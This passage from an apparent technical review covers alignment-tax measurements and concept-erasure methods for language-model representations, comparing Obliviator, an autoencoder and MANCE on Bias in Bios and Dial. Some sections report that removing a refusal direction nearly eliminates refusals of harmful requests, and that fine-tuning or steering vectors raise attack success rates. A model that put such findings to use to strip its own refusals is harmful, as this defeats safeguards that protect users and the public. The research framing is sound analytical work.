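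Sun and colleagues use a different projection. They compute gradients on 200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness, then remove any component along these gradients from the safety update. This protects an ability only near the weights at which the gradients were computed. When they recomputed the projection every five steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, was 3.35%, compared with 3.33% before training. With a projection computed only once, accuracy fell to 1.50%, about the same as with no projection.

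The projection also did little to preserve an ability outside the two reference sets. In supervised training, the score on AdvGLUE, a test with adversarially altered text, fell from 77.6% to about 70% with or without the projection.

Adding a vector to a model's representations to make it more sycophantic can also weaken its refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses projection to remove from such a vector a direction that had reduced safety when steering other behaviors. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the modified vector raised the attack success rate by 4.7 percentage points instead of 10.6 and preserved the effect on sycophancy.

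### Evidence on scaling with width

Young proposes measuring each task's tax rate in models of increasing width. The rates for arithmetic and translation should fall toward zero, while those for persuasive writing and chemistry should level off. Nobody appears to have published this test, or a test of whether tax rates measured before safety training predict which capabilities the training will degrade most.

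*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides the closest evidence for the packing part. In four families of language models, the vectors used to output each token (a word or part of a word) had an average squared overlap roughly proportional to 1/width, as in the packing formula. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that such measurements concern the output layer and do not identify the mechanism in the rest of the network. Overlap between a concept and a capability, such as safety and mathematics, could also scale differently from overlap between tokens.

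Measured losses do not fall steadily with model size. After Sun and colleagues gave three Qwen2.5 models supervised safety training, instruction-following scores fell by 5.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 3.3 for the 3-billion model and 7.0 for the 7-billion model. This is only a rough test, because the 3-billion model also gained the least on StrongReject, a safety test, and a smaller shift would lower the instruction-following score less whatever the angle between the safety and capability directions.

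Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how the "alignment burden" needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with size in Qwen2.5 models. The burden was almost constant for truthfulness but grew roughly with the square root of model size for the models' self-reported dispositions. However, burden is not the same as lost capability, and the study compared models by total size instead of width.

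### Curvature and the choice of coordinates

Young's capability directions are slopes. If a capability is at its peak, its slope is zero, and any small shift either lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. The size of the loss depends on the curvature.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi et al., ICML 2026) uses curvature to study how an aligned model can learn new tasks without losing its alignment. It approximates the alignment lost through a weight change δ as ½δᵀFδ, where the Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in each direction. The estimated loss from a step of length 0.1 is 0.005 in a direction with sensitivity 1 and 0.5 in a direction with sensitivity 100.

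Limiting this cost confines δ to an ellipsoid. Batra and colleagues derive a formula for what they call the alignment tax, the task performance that a developer must give up to stay inside the ellipsoid. Their tax therefore measures what is lost by protecting alignment while adding abilities, whereas Young's measures how much existing abilities decline when safety is added. Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, predicted and actual degradation matched closely (R² = 0.991). This supports the quadratic approximation in one model but does not test how the tax changes with width.

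Curvature also better justifies Young's squared projection. If a capability is at its peak and is sensitive only to shifts along c, with curvature k, then a shift of length B along v lowers it by ½kB²cos²α. This loss is proportional to τ and doesn't depend on the sign of the overlap.

The angle between v and c depends on how one measures distance. Suppose v lies along the first of two axes and c is 60 degrees away. If shifts along the second axis use up the budget three times as fast as shifts along the first, then in Young's theory, one rescales the axes before measuring the angle. The angle becomes 30 degrees, the tax rate rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the free gain falls from 0.866B to 0.5B. *Flag Varieties* (2026) proves that the only measure of alignment between two subspaces that stays the same under every change of coordinates is the dimension of their intersection. A tax rate calculated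 from raw representations could therefore be far from the one that matters for training.

### Whether safety has a direction

Refusal seems to involve several directions, although the theory is simplest if safety occupies only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing one safety-related refusal direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Refusals almost disappeared on two sets of harmful requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety.

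Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the parts of the weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier alignment training. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability, and removing random directions separated harmfulness from mathematical ability at least as well.

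Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the representations of useful and harmful prompts overlapped more than random subspaces would, and in some cases more than those of two sets of harmful prompts. They conclude that safety is highly entangled with general learning. But their overlap measure averages over many directions, so one distinct refusal direction would barely affect it. The results are evidence against a large, separate safety subspace, but they don't rule out a single direction that could be removed with little loss of capability.

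The relevant directions can also move during training. In a *RefusalGuard* (2026) experiment, ordinary fine-tuning reduced a measure of alignment with the original refusal directions from 0.91 to 0.63, while the success rate of attacks rose from 7% to 41%. If we measure how much capability a model loses when a concept is removed before training, that measurement may therefore no longer be accurate afterward.

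## Information kept and ability kept

Mutual information stays the same when an erasure function gives every representation a new, unique label. But relabeling can change the coordinates of the representations, and with them the angles and distances between them. Most people who use representations rely on their coordinates, for example to find similar texts or to train a small classifier. An erasure function can therefore lose no more bits than the theoretical minimum and still produce representations that these people can't use.

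### A shuffled codebook

Suppose a model represents each of eight equally likely hotel review sentences by one number. The sentences form four pairs, and the two sentences in each pair have similar meanings. A function then shuffles the numbers among the sentences.

| Sentence | Review | Original code | Shuffled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room was spotless | Positive | 1 | 5 |
| Our room was very clean | Positive | 2 | 9 |
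| The staff were kind | Positive | 4 | 11 |
| Everyone at the desk was friendly | Positive | 5 | 1 |
| The bed was broken | Negative | 8 | 4 |
| My bed had collapsed | Negative | 9 | 12 |
| The soup was cold | Negative | 11 | 2 |
| Our soup came cold | Negative | 12 | 8 |

The original codes carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each shuffled code still belongs to exactly one sentence, so Z keeps all 3 bits, including the bit that separates positive from negative reviews.

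With the original codes, a nearest-neighbour search, which returns the sentence with the closest code, always finds the one with a similar meaning. A classifier that labels every code below 6.5 positive is always right. With the shuffled codes, the search always returns a sentence of the opposite sentiment. For example, it matches "Everyone at the desk was friendly" with "The soup was cold". The old classifier labels four of the eight sentences correctly, and a classifier with the best new cutoff labels five correctly.

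Anyone who has the codebook can undo the shuffle, and a classifier can memorize eight codes. Neither helps much with real text, because new sentences keep arriving and, if the codes are random, the labels of known sentences give almost no information about the label of a new one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* allows random one-to-one maps when the points in each group are equally likely, so an erasure map can keep all H(X|A) bits and still scramble the data in this way.

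### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure of what a limited set of predictors can extract. They call the set a predictive family, V. Each predictor f takes an input x, or a blank ∅, and returns a probability for every value of Y. The family must also allow a predictor to ignore its input. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve:

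H_V(Y|X) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the predictor sees only the blank. V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

For the hotel reviews, let Y be the sentiment and V the set of logistic regressions. Half the reviews are positive, so H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit. With the original codes, making the logistic curve steeper around 6.5 brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. With the shuffled codes, the positive and negative reviews both have an average code of 6.5. As in the theory behind LEACE, logistic regression then cannot beat a constant guess, so the V-information is zero. The mutual information between the codes and sentiment is 1 bit in both cases.

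If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with a fixed spread of errors, it equals the variance in Y that the best regression explains. V-information is also asymmetric. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that predicting Y from Z can be easy when predicting Z from Y is hard, or the reverse.

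### How processing can raise it

Under the data processing inequality, no function of X can have more mutual information with Y than X has. This doesn't hold for V-information, which rises from 0 to 1 bit when the original order of the hotel codes is restored.

Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. With unlimited computing power, one could recover a message from its encrypted version and the public key, so the message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with any label. A language classifier can extract almost nothing from the encrypted version, but decryption makes the label predictable again. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the data processing inequality, because decryption creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

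As a milder example, language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse, even though reversing a text loses no bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites this difference as evidence that information depends on what an observer can compute.

A floor in bits can therefore overstate a user's loss as well as understate it. In the 90%/50% example, perfect erasure removes at least 0.4 bits about the task and limits every classifier to 80% accuracy. Suppose the original representation stores the label in a form so scrambled that the user's small classifier does no better than always answering 1, which gives 70%. Replacing that representation with the three-segment Z then raises the user's accuracy from 70% to 80%, despite the loss of 0.4 bits.

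Measuring usefulness with a limited family of predictors makes sense if the developer knows which predictors users have. Measuring leakage this way is riskier, because an adversary can choose a predictor from another family. Xu and colleagues tested this risk on three datasets common in fairness research. They trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network, then tried to recover the attribute with other types. The representations mostly resisted the type they were trained against but leaked the attribute to others.

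### Estimating mutual information from samples

Experimenters rarely know the true distribution of a representation, and in high dimensions they cannot estimate it by counting how often each vector occurs. Suppose Z consists of a vector of 768 random numbers for each of 1,000 people, generated independently of any facts about them. No vector occurs twice, so each one in the sample corresponds to exactly one person and one gender. An estimate from these counts would imply that Z reveals gender completely and has lost no other information, even though Z contains no information about these people.

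Neural estimators avoid this error but have others. Xu and colleagues point out that estimates from one of them, CPC, cannot exceed log₂ N bits for a batch of N examples. With 1,024 examples, the limit is 10 bits. If an erasure method reduced the true information about X from 20 bits to 12, the CPC estimate could be 10 bits both times and miss the 8-bit loss. For another estimator, NWJ, the variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

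V-information is easier to estimate because it only requires training predictors from a chosen family. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family is not too complex, the error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. But the guarantee is loose. If all predicted probabilities are between 1% and 99%, then with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, one of the two terms in the bound alone allows an error of 0.36 bits. That is more than a third of the information in a balanced yes-or-no concept, although actual errors may be much smaller.

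### Weak probes

A weak probe for the concept makes erasure look more complete and less damaging to capability than it is. A weak probe for the task makes the damage look greater than it is, because the experimenter records task information as lost when the edit has only made it harder to read.

Akbari and colleagues tried to erase gender from biographies with a single neural network instead of their full method. Neural probes predicted gender from the resulting representation only at chance level, but a support vector machine, a classifier that compares new points with stored examples, was right about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The original representation still contained the gender information, but the neural probes had missed it because they were hard to train on that representation.

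No single type of probe is always the strongest. Simai and colleagues used three types of probe to test their erased representations on two sets of tweets. The erased concept was whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, which researchers use as a proxy for race.

| Dataset | Chance level | Neural network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
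| DIAL-Mention | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

On DIAL-Mention, this neural network detected less than half as much leakage as the nearest-neighbour probe. On DIAL-Sentiment, the nearest-neighbour probe detected the least leakage of any probe.

Simai and colleagues also ran a test that uses no classifier. They measured the statistical dependence between Z and the concept, and compared it with the dependence after randomly shuffling the labels. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test detected no dependence in any of 20 samples from either dataset. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from DIAL-Mention and 10 of 20 from DIAL-Sentiment, when false alarms would account for about one in 20. The erasure was therefore incomplete, but samples of 1,000 tweets were too small to show it.

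Like the shuffled codebook, a reversible edit can lower probes' accuracy without removing information. In another experiment, Simai and colleagues used an edit called MiMiC, which matched the averages and covariances of the representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes trained after the edit detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When the researchers inverted the edit before probing, accuracy rose to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on unedited representations. An adversary who knows the published formula can also invert the edit.

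### Chance level with unequal classes

A probe with 63% accuracy on DIAL-Sentiment may have learned nothing, even though that accuracy would suggest substantial leakage when compared with a chance level of 50%. Task accuracy can mislead in the same way. About 30% of the people in the biographies are professors, so a classifier can reach 30% accuracy by always guessing "professor", even if the representation has kept nothing useful for predicting professions.

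Even the best possible probe can perform at chance level when Z leaks information about a concept. Suppose a concept holds for 10% of inputs, and Z is a flag set for 20% of inputs. The concept holds for 40% of the flagged inputs and 2.5% of the others. The concept is more likely absent than present in both groups, so the best classifier always answers "no" and is right 90% of the time, as it would be without Z. But the flag carries 0.14 of the concept's 0.47 bits of entropy. If the experimenter weights the two classes equally, a probe that follows the flag scores 83%, against a chance level of 50%. Average log loss, as used in V-information, would also reveal the leak.

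How an experimenter selects the data can change how much ability erasure actually removes. Akbari and colleagues erased race from tweet representations produced by DeepMoji, an older language model. They varied the share of happy tweets that were in African-American English, and varied the share among sad tweets in the opposite direction, so when 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English, 20% of sad tweets were. The table gives the accuracy of sentiment predictions before erasure and after erasure had reduced the race probe's accuracy to 55%.

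| Share among happy tweets | Before | After | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 6.0 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 11.3 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 14.6 |

The researchers attribute the growing loss to a biased estimate of the dependence between race and the representation. But race and sentiment really are correlated in the skewed samples, so erasing one must remove some information about the other. Either way, the loss measured on such a sample can be far higher than in a population where the two are unrelated.

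### HSIC and reconstruction

Mutual information is hard to estimate, so erasure methods need a substitute measure of how much of X they are keeping. One candidate is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between pairs of smooth functions, one of each variable. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two points, determines which functions count as smooth. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent, so minimizing the HSIC between Z and A is a sound way to pursue erasure. Both Obliviator and the method of Simai and colleagues do this.

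Obliviator also maximizes the HSIC between Z and X to preserve information, which is harder to justify. Simai and colleagues prove that HSIC does not determine mutual information. They shrink Z by a constant factor, which loses no information but brings HSIC toward zero because a kernel of fixed width barely distinguishes nearby points. For example, suppose X is a fair coin flip coded as 0 or 1 and Z is a copy of X. With the kernel exp(−distance²), HSIC is 0.1. Dividing Z by ten cuts HSIC to 0.0016, although Z still identifies the result of every flip.

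Akbari and colleagues prevent such changes of scale by normalizing the vectors, but HSIC can still be higher for a representation that keeps less information. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 10 or 10.1. One representation sends the two small values to a point on a circle of radius 1 and the two large values to the opposite point, which keeps one bit. Another puts the four values at the corners of a square inscribed in the same circle, with similar values at neighbouring corners, which keeps both bits. With the same kernel, HSIC is 0.244 for the first and 0.123 for the second, so maximizing HSIC would select the first. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that HSIC combines all the ways in which two variables depend on each other into one sum, so the optimization is likely to discard the weaker ones.

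Reconstruction is a better substitute. When Z is independent of A, I(X;Z) equals I(X;Z|A), as in the derivation of the price of perfect erasure. Writing out the second quantity gives

I(X;Z) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A).

The data fix the first term, so keeping as much information as possible means minimizing the second, which is the uncertainty about X that remains when Z and A are known. Simai and colleagues therefore train a decoder to reconstruct X from Z and A. The decoder needs A as an input because otherwise encoding the concept in Z could reduce the reconstruction error.

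Their decoder minimizes squared error, which does not measure uncertainty in bits. If X includes a fair coin flip coded as ±0.01, omitting it from Z adds only 0.0001 to the squared error but loses a full bit. Simai and colleagues prove a guarantee for data without such fine detail. Suppose everything in X apart from the concept takes one of eight equally likely values at least 1 apart, and recovering this value from X does not amplify errors in X. A mean squared error of 0.01 then means Z keeps at least 2.65 of the 3 bits. If the values can be as little as 0.1 apart, the same error gives no guarantee.

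The identity also holds for scrambled representations, since a powerful enough decoder can unscramble them. Using a small decoder discourages scrambling, which may help explain why this method preserved more profession accuracy than Obliviator. But a representation that works for a new classifier may still be unusable for a model trained on the original representations. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-7B with decoded versions steered away from toxicity, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding the vectors without steering damaged the text in the same way, so the damage came from small reconstruction errors, not the change of concept.

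## Measured costs of erasing attributes from text embeddings

Researchers usually measure the cost of erasing an attribute on Bias in Bios and two collections of tweets known as Dial. The numbers of men and women in each profession in Bias in Bios are public, so one can calculate the highest accuracy that perfect erasure allows and compare it with the accuracy each method kept.

### The benchmarks

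*Bias in Bios* searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that start with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. It kept the 28 most frequent occupations and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The resulting dataset has 397,340 biographies, ranging from 118,400 for professors to 1,406 for rappers. Many later experiments use a slightly smaller version. According to LabHC, which hosts a copy, 5,557 of the biographies had become unavailable.

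The team also tried the simplest form of erasure, deleting first names and words such as "she" and "Mr" from the text. Occupation classifiers stayed about as accurate as before. But a neural network trained on the remaining words still identified gender 68.2% of the time, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. Words left in the text, such as "husband" and "women", still indicated gender.

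Gender helps a classifier predict a person's occupation from a biography, so removing it can lower accuracy. Removing first names and swapping the gendered words in the biographies changed 4.6% to 12.2% of the predicted occupations, depending on the classifier. One classifier correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones.

The Dial datasets use dialect as a proxy for race. The task in DIAL-Sentiment is to distinguish happy tweets from sad ones, and the task in DIAL-Mention is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. Calculating a ceiling for these tasks would require counts of each task label by dialect.

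### The accuracy ceiling for Bias in Bios

Zhao and Gordon's theorem limits accuracy after perfect erasure to at most 1 − (s × d), where s is the smaller group's share and d is the distance between the two groups' label distributions. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (2022) gives the number of men and women in each profession for a training set of 257,478 biographies. The percentages, accuracy ceiling and figures in bits below are new calculations from those counts, not published results.

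| Profession | Men | Women | Share of all men | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 42,130 | 34,618 | 30.4% | 29.2% |
| Attorney | 13,064 | 8,105 | 9.4% | 6.8% |
| Surgeon | 7,521 | 1,308 | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| Software engineer | 3,783 | 709 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Psychologist | 4,530 | 7,415 | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Nurse | 1,127 | 11,189 | 0.8% | 9.4% |
| All 28 professions | 138,780 | 118,698 | 100% | 100% |

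Over all 28 professions, d is 0.227, of which nurses account for 0.086. Women make up 46.1% of the biographies, so the accuracy ceiling is 1 − 0.461 × 0.227, or 89.5%. A classifier at the ceiling would label every man correctly and 22.7% of the women incorrectly, for example by calling some nurses surgeons. Requiring the same error rate for both groups lowers the ceiling only to 88.6%. The counts for the full dataset in *Balancing the Scales* (2024) give almost the same ceiling, 89.3%.

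The link between profession and gender is weak when measured in bits. Their mutual information, I(Y;A), is 0.094 bits, about 2.5% of the 3.80 bits of entropy in profession. Someone who knows only the profession can guess the gender correctly 62.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for always guessing "male". *TaCo* reports a consistent figure of at least 62%.

The classifiers in these experiments were below the 89.5% ceiling before any erasure. Simai and colleagues predicted professions with 80.5% accuracy from BERT embeddings, 83.4% from LLaMA-3.2-1B and 84.8% from DeepSeek-LLM-7B. The ceiling would force a loss only on a classifier that started above it, so it does not show that erasing gender from these embeddings must reduce accuracy.

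The floor in bits does apply to all three sets of embeddings. Probes can read gender from them with at least 99.4% accuracy, so the embedding X almost determines gender A. Perfect erasure must therefore remove about 0.094 bits of what the embeddings reveal about profession. A user who needs calibrated probabilities would notice this loss, but one who needs only the most likely profession might not.

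The ceiling also rises quickly when the erasure is imperfect. Suppose a representation marks 18.4% of the men as certainly male and makes everyone else look the same. The best probe would identify gender only 56% of the time, about two points better than always guessing "male". But the distance between the groups' representations would be 0.184, and the ceiling would rise to 98%. Most published results have at least this much measured leakage, so even a very accurate classifier would not necessarily lose much accuracy at the levels of erasure they report.

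### Obliviator

Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues' method, transforms the embeddings gradually, in rounds of two steps. In the first step, a small neural network learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping that output dependent on both the original embeddings and the current round's input. A supervised version also uses the task labels, such as professions.

The second step searches for smooth functions of the network's output that covary strongly with the information to be kept but do not covary with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round, which makes the useful information easier for the next network to find. When the researchers trained a single network without the second step, the accuracy of the gender probe fell at first, then leveled off above chance, even with four hidden layers.

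After each round, Akbari and colleagues train new probes for the concept and the task. Plotting the two accuracies against each other gives a trade-off curve, which shows how much task accuracy drops with each further reduction in leakage.

The earlier methods in the comparison were INLP, FaRM, KRaM, a kernel method called kSAL and an adversarial method called AdS. None of them fully erased the concept. The table shows how far above chance a probe could still predict it after the most thorough of these methods.

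| Dataset | Original BERT embeddings | Embeddings from BERT fine-tuned on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 8 points | 14 points |
| DIAL-Sentiment | 9 points | 13 points |
| DIAL-Mention | 12 points | 12 points |

Two of these methods, FaRM and KRaM, also reduced accuracy at predicting profession to near chance on embeddings from GPT-2, an older language model. KRaM did better on LLaMA embeddings but still did not fully erase gender.

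Obliviator reached chance level or close to it on all three datasets, but the last few points took the longest. On the biographies with original BERT embeddings and no profession labels, it took 157 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 60%, and another 324 seconds to reach chance. Profession labels made the biggest difference to task accuracy in these late stages. Akbari and colleagues suggest that without labels, the network has to infer which information matters from the embeddings, where task information can be a weak signal among many. With fine-tuned embeddings, the supervised version removed race on both Dial tasks with very little loss in task accuracy.

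One fairness test suggests that some gender information remained in the biography representations after Obliviator was applied. The test measures the average difference between men and women in how often a classifier predicts each profession. If the representations were independent of gender, this gap would be zero apart from sampling error. Obliviator reduced it only from 0.0204 to 0.0147 for BERT and from 0.0205 to 0.0120 for DeepSeek. On DIAL-Mention, it reduced the corresponding gap between dialects much more, from 0.219 to 0.006.

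### The conditional autoencoder

The method of Simai and colleagues trains two networks together. An encoder compresses each embedding to a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the embedding from the code and the recorded gender. The training objective is

(squared reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(code, gender).

A higher λ makes the erasure more thorough. After training, the code is the erased representation, and computing it for a new input requires no gender or profession label.

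The method's theory assumes that each embedding is a reversible function of the concept and some other content U, and that U is independent of the concept. If U is meant to include profession, the independence assumption is false for Bias in Bios, because profession and gender have 0.094 bits of mutual information. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealized and that, when it fails, no method can erase the concept while preserving all of U.

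Simai and colleagues ran a simulation with three hidden coordinates, in which the concept is the quartile of a score whose correlation with the first coordinate is α. The lower bound for numerical tasks extends to this four-category concept if one replaces the squared correlation with the share of the coordinate's variance that the categories explain, which here is 0.86α². Perfect erasure must therefore lose at least 5% of the first coordinate's variance when α is 0.25, 22% when α is 0.5 and 86% when α is 1. They report that most of the coordinate is still recoverable for α up to 0.5, which fits this bound. A large part of the decline at higher α was unavoidable.

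On the biographies, they compared their method with both versions of Obliviator at similar levels of gender accuracy:

| Embeddings | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy before | After, autoencoder | After, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | about 74% | 56% without profession labels, 61% with them |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | not given | about 70% | 56% to 65% |
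| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | 83.4% | about 81% | 66% to 74% |

For BERT, the autoencoder lost about 6.5 points and Obliviator lost 19.5 or 24.5. The smallest possible loss at this level of leakage is therefore between zero, which is consistent with the ceiling, and the autoencoder's 6.5 points.

The LLaMA result is the least informative about erasure, although it looks the best. A classifier can predict gender from the representation with 63% accuracy, as well as it could from each person's true profession alone. A method could in principle reduce gender accuracy to that level without losing any accuracy on professions.

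Erasing gender more thoroughly makes professions harder to predict. After 200 rounds of training on BERT embeddings, probes predicted gender with 60.4% accuracy and professions with 76.3%. After 500 rounds, the figures were 54.7% and 72.3%, so the loss in profession accuracy had grown from 4.2 points to 8.2. The measured loss also depends on the probe. In another test of the erased biographies, a neural network predicted professions with 73.3% accuracy and a support vector machine with 75.4%, a difference of about two points.

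These results are somewhat optimistic because Simai and colleagues trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. They chose runs for the other methods the same way, so this selection should affect the comparison between methods less than it affects the size of the reported losses.

Another of their experiments suggests that the true loss of information may be much smaller. They gave the decoder the code of each biography but the same gender label for everyone, then trained a new probe on the reconstructed embeddings. It predicted professions with 80.0% accuracy for BERT, 84.5% for DeepSeek and 82.8% for LLaMA, all within about 0.6 points of the accuracy on the original embeddings. The decoder had no other information about the individual biography, so everything the probe used must have been in the code.

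There are two possible explanations. The code may hold more information about professions than a probe can easily read, in which case most of BERT's 6.5-point loss reflects information that became harder to read rather than information that was erased. Or this autoencoder may have erased gender less thoroughly, so that its code retained more of everything. Probing the reconstructed embeddings for the person's original gender would help decide between them. Simai and colleagues did this for Llama-2-7B, where a new probe recovered the original gender 63.3% of the time and profession accuracy fell from 56.2% to 49.5%. Accuracy fell substantially even though erasure was incomplete, so the near-zero loss may not hold once gender is fully erased.

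On the tweets, the autoencoder matched supervised Obliviator on DIAL-Mention without using task labels. On DIAL-Sentiment, when each method left a gap of about 0.03 between dialects in a classifier's predictions, the autoencoder's representation gave roughly 69% accuracy, compared with 60% for Obliviator without sentiment labels and 67% with them.

### MANCE

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tried to reduce the damage by keeping the edited vectors close to ones that the language model really produces. They assume that these vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, called a manifold, and that leaving this surface is what corrupts other information. MANCE, short for manifold aware concept erasure, repeats these steps:

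1. Train a neural probe to predict the concept. The method retrains it every eight rounds.
2. For each vector, find the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
3. Find the nearest unedited vectors and the main directions in which they differ from one another. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these.
4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, but move the vector by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbors.

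The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest difference between the two groups' covariances. Unlike Obliviator, MANCE keeps the original number of dimensions, so a developer could put the edited vectors back into the language model.

Avitan and colleagues tested three concepts on vectors from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Besides gender, they erased sycophancy, with the preferred answer as the task, and the safety of a response, with its helpfulness as the task. They set a limit on the loss of task accuracy and then looked for the most thorough erasure that each method achieved within it. These are the averages for a limit of 5 points:

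| Method | Leakage above chance | Cases at chance, out of those within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.7 points | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 points | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 points | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 34 of 38 |

IGBP is a nonlinear method that repeatedly trains a probe and moves the vectors to the boundary between its two predictions. A case counts as "at chance" if the probe's accuracy is within half a percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the larger group.

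The methods differed most clearly on gender. When profession accuracy could drop by at most 5 points, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction accuracy to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. With a 1-point limit, MANCE++ succeeded in only three models. Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy.

If these results are right, most models lose no more than 5 points when gender is removed completely, fewer than BERT lost with the autoencoder. But the evidence for complete removal is weaker. Avitan and colleagues trained on 7,200 biographies from a sample of 12,000, while Simai and colleagues trained on about 257,000. A probe with thousands of input dimensions and only 7,200 training examples can easily miss a faint signal.

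The researchers also chose which results to report in a way that favors chance-level accuracy. Each method produces a series of increasingly edited vectors, and they reported the step where the probe's test accuracy was closest to chance. With 2,400 test examples, that accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so some steps will land within half a point of chance by luck. They applied the same rule to the other iterative methods, so MANCE++ may well be better than Obliviator, but the count of 12 models probably overstates how often gender was fully removed. The paper also reports Obliviator's performance inconsistently, with all 39 cases within the 5-point limit in one table and only 13 in another.

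Avitan and colleagues tested whether the manifold matters by building a version of MANCE++ that follows the probe's direction without projecting it. This version left 6 to 10 points of leakage and often exceeded the limits on lost accuracy. But it also replaced each vector's separate distance limit with one step size for all vectors, so its poor performance could come from steps that were too large for some of them.

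A further experiment, on image embeddings of celebrity faces, shows that erasing an attribute can do more damage to other attributes that are strongly correlated with it. MANCE++ erased each of 40 attributes in turn, such as whether the face is male. The damage stayed within a 3-point limit for all 40 when measured on the five attributes least correlated with the erased one, but for only 34 when measured on the five most correlated. For instance, wearing lipstick and being male have a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value, so erasing one must remove much of the information about the other.

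### Does the cost come from the language model?

Obliviator preserved more accuracy in predicting profession from LLaMA and DeepSeek embeddings than from BERT embeddings. Akbari and colleagues therefore attribute the trade-off between erasure and accuracy to what a language model has learned.

The fine-tuning experiments support part of this claim. With a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions, Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to about 60% while profession accuracy stayed around 85%, which is higher than the original BERT embeddings allowed before any erasure. The people's professions and genders were essentially the same, so the improvement had to come from how the model represented them.

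The comparison between models is weaker evidence because it depends on the erasure method. With the autoencoder, DeepSeek lost about 8.5 points of accuracy and BERT about 6.5, at similar levels of leakage, so DeepSeek's lead shrank from 4 points to 2. When Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator on DeepSeek, even the better result was roughly 70% accuracy, almost 15 points below the original. This is hard to reconcile with the "mild degradation" that Akbari and colleagues describe for the supervised version. Much of the difference between models in Akbari and colleagues' curves may therefore reflect how well Obliviator works on each kind of embedding, rather than how much gender and profession overlap in it.

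Gender and profession are also linked in the data, which limits accuracy to 89.5% however good the language model is. The link may not be as strong elsewhere, since people with online biographies are not a representative sample of the workforce. But none of the tested models was accurate enough for this limit to explain its loss, so the claim of Akbari and colleagues remains plausible for the losses they measured.

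The sample that a developer uses for erasure can itself add to the loss of accuracy. In the experiment with DeepMoji embeddings, the loss of sentiment accuracy grew from 0.9 to 14.6 points as Akbari and colleagues made race and sentiment more correlated. The test tweets seem to have had a more even mix than the skewed samples, because accuracy before erasure fell from 75.4% to 72.4% as the correlation increased. If the test tweets had been equally skewed, accuracy before erasure should have risen, because race would have helped to predict sentiment. In the most skewed sample, race alone would have given 80% accuracy.

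In that case, most of the 14.6 points were avoidable. Obliviator had learned to remove sentiment information because sentiment indicated race in the skewed sample, but it did so much less in the test tweets. A developer could reduce such a loss by fitting the eraser to a sample that matches the population it will be used on, without changing the language model or the erasure method.

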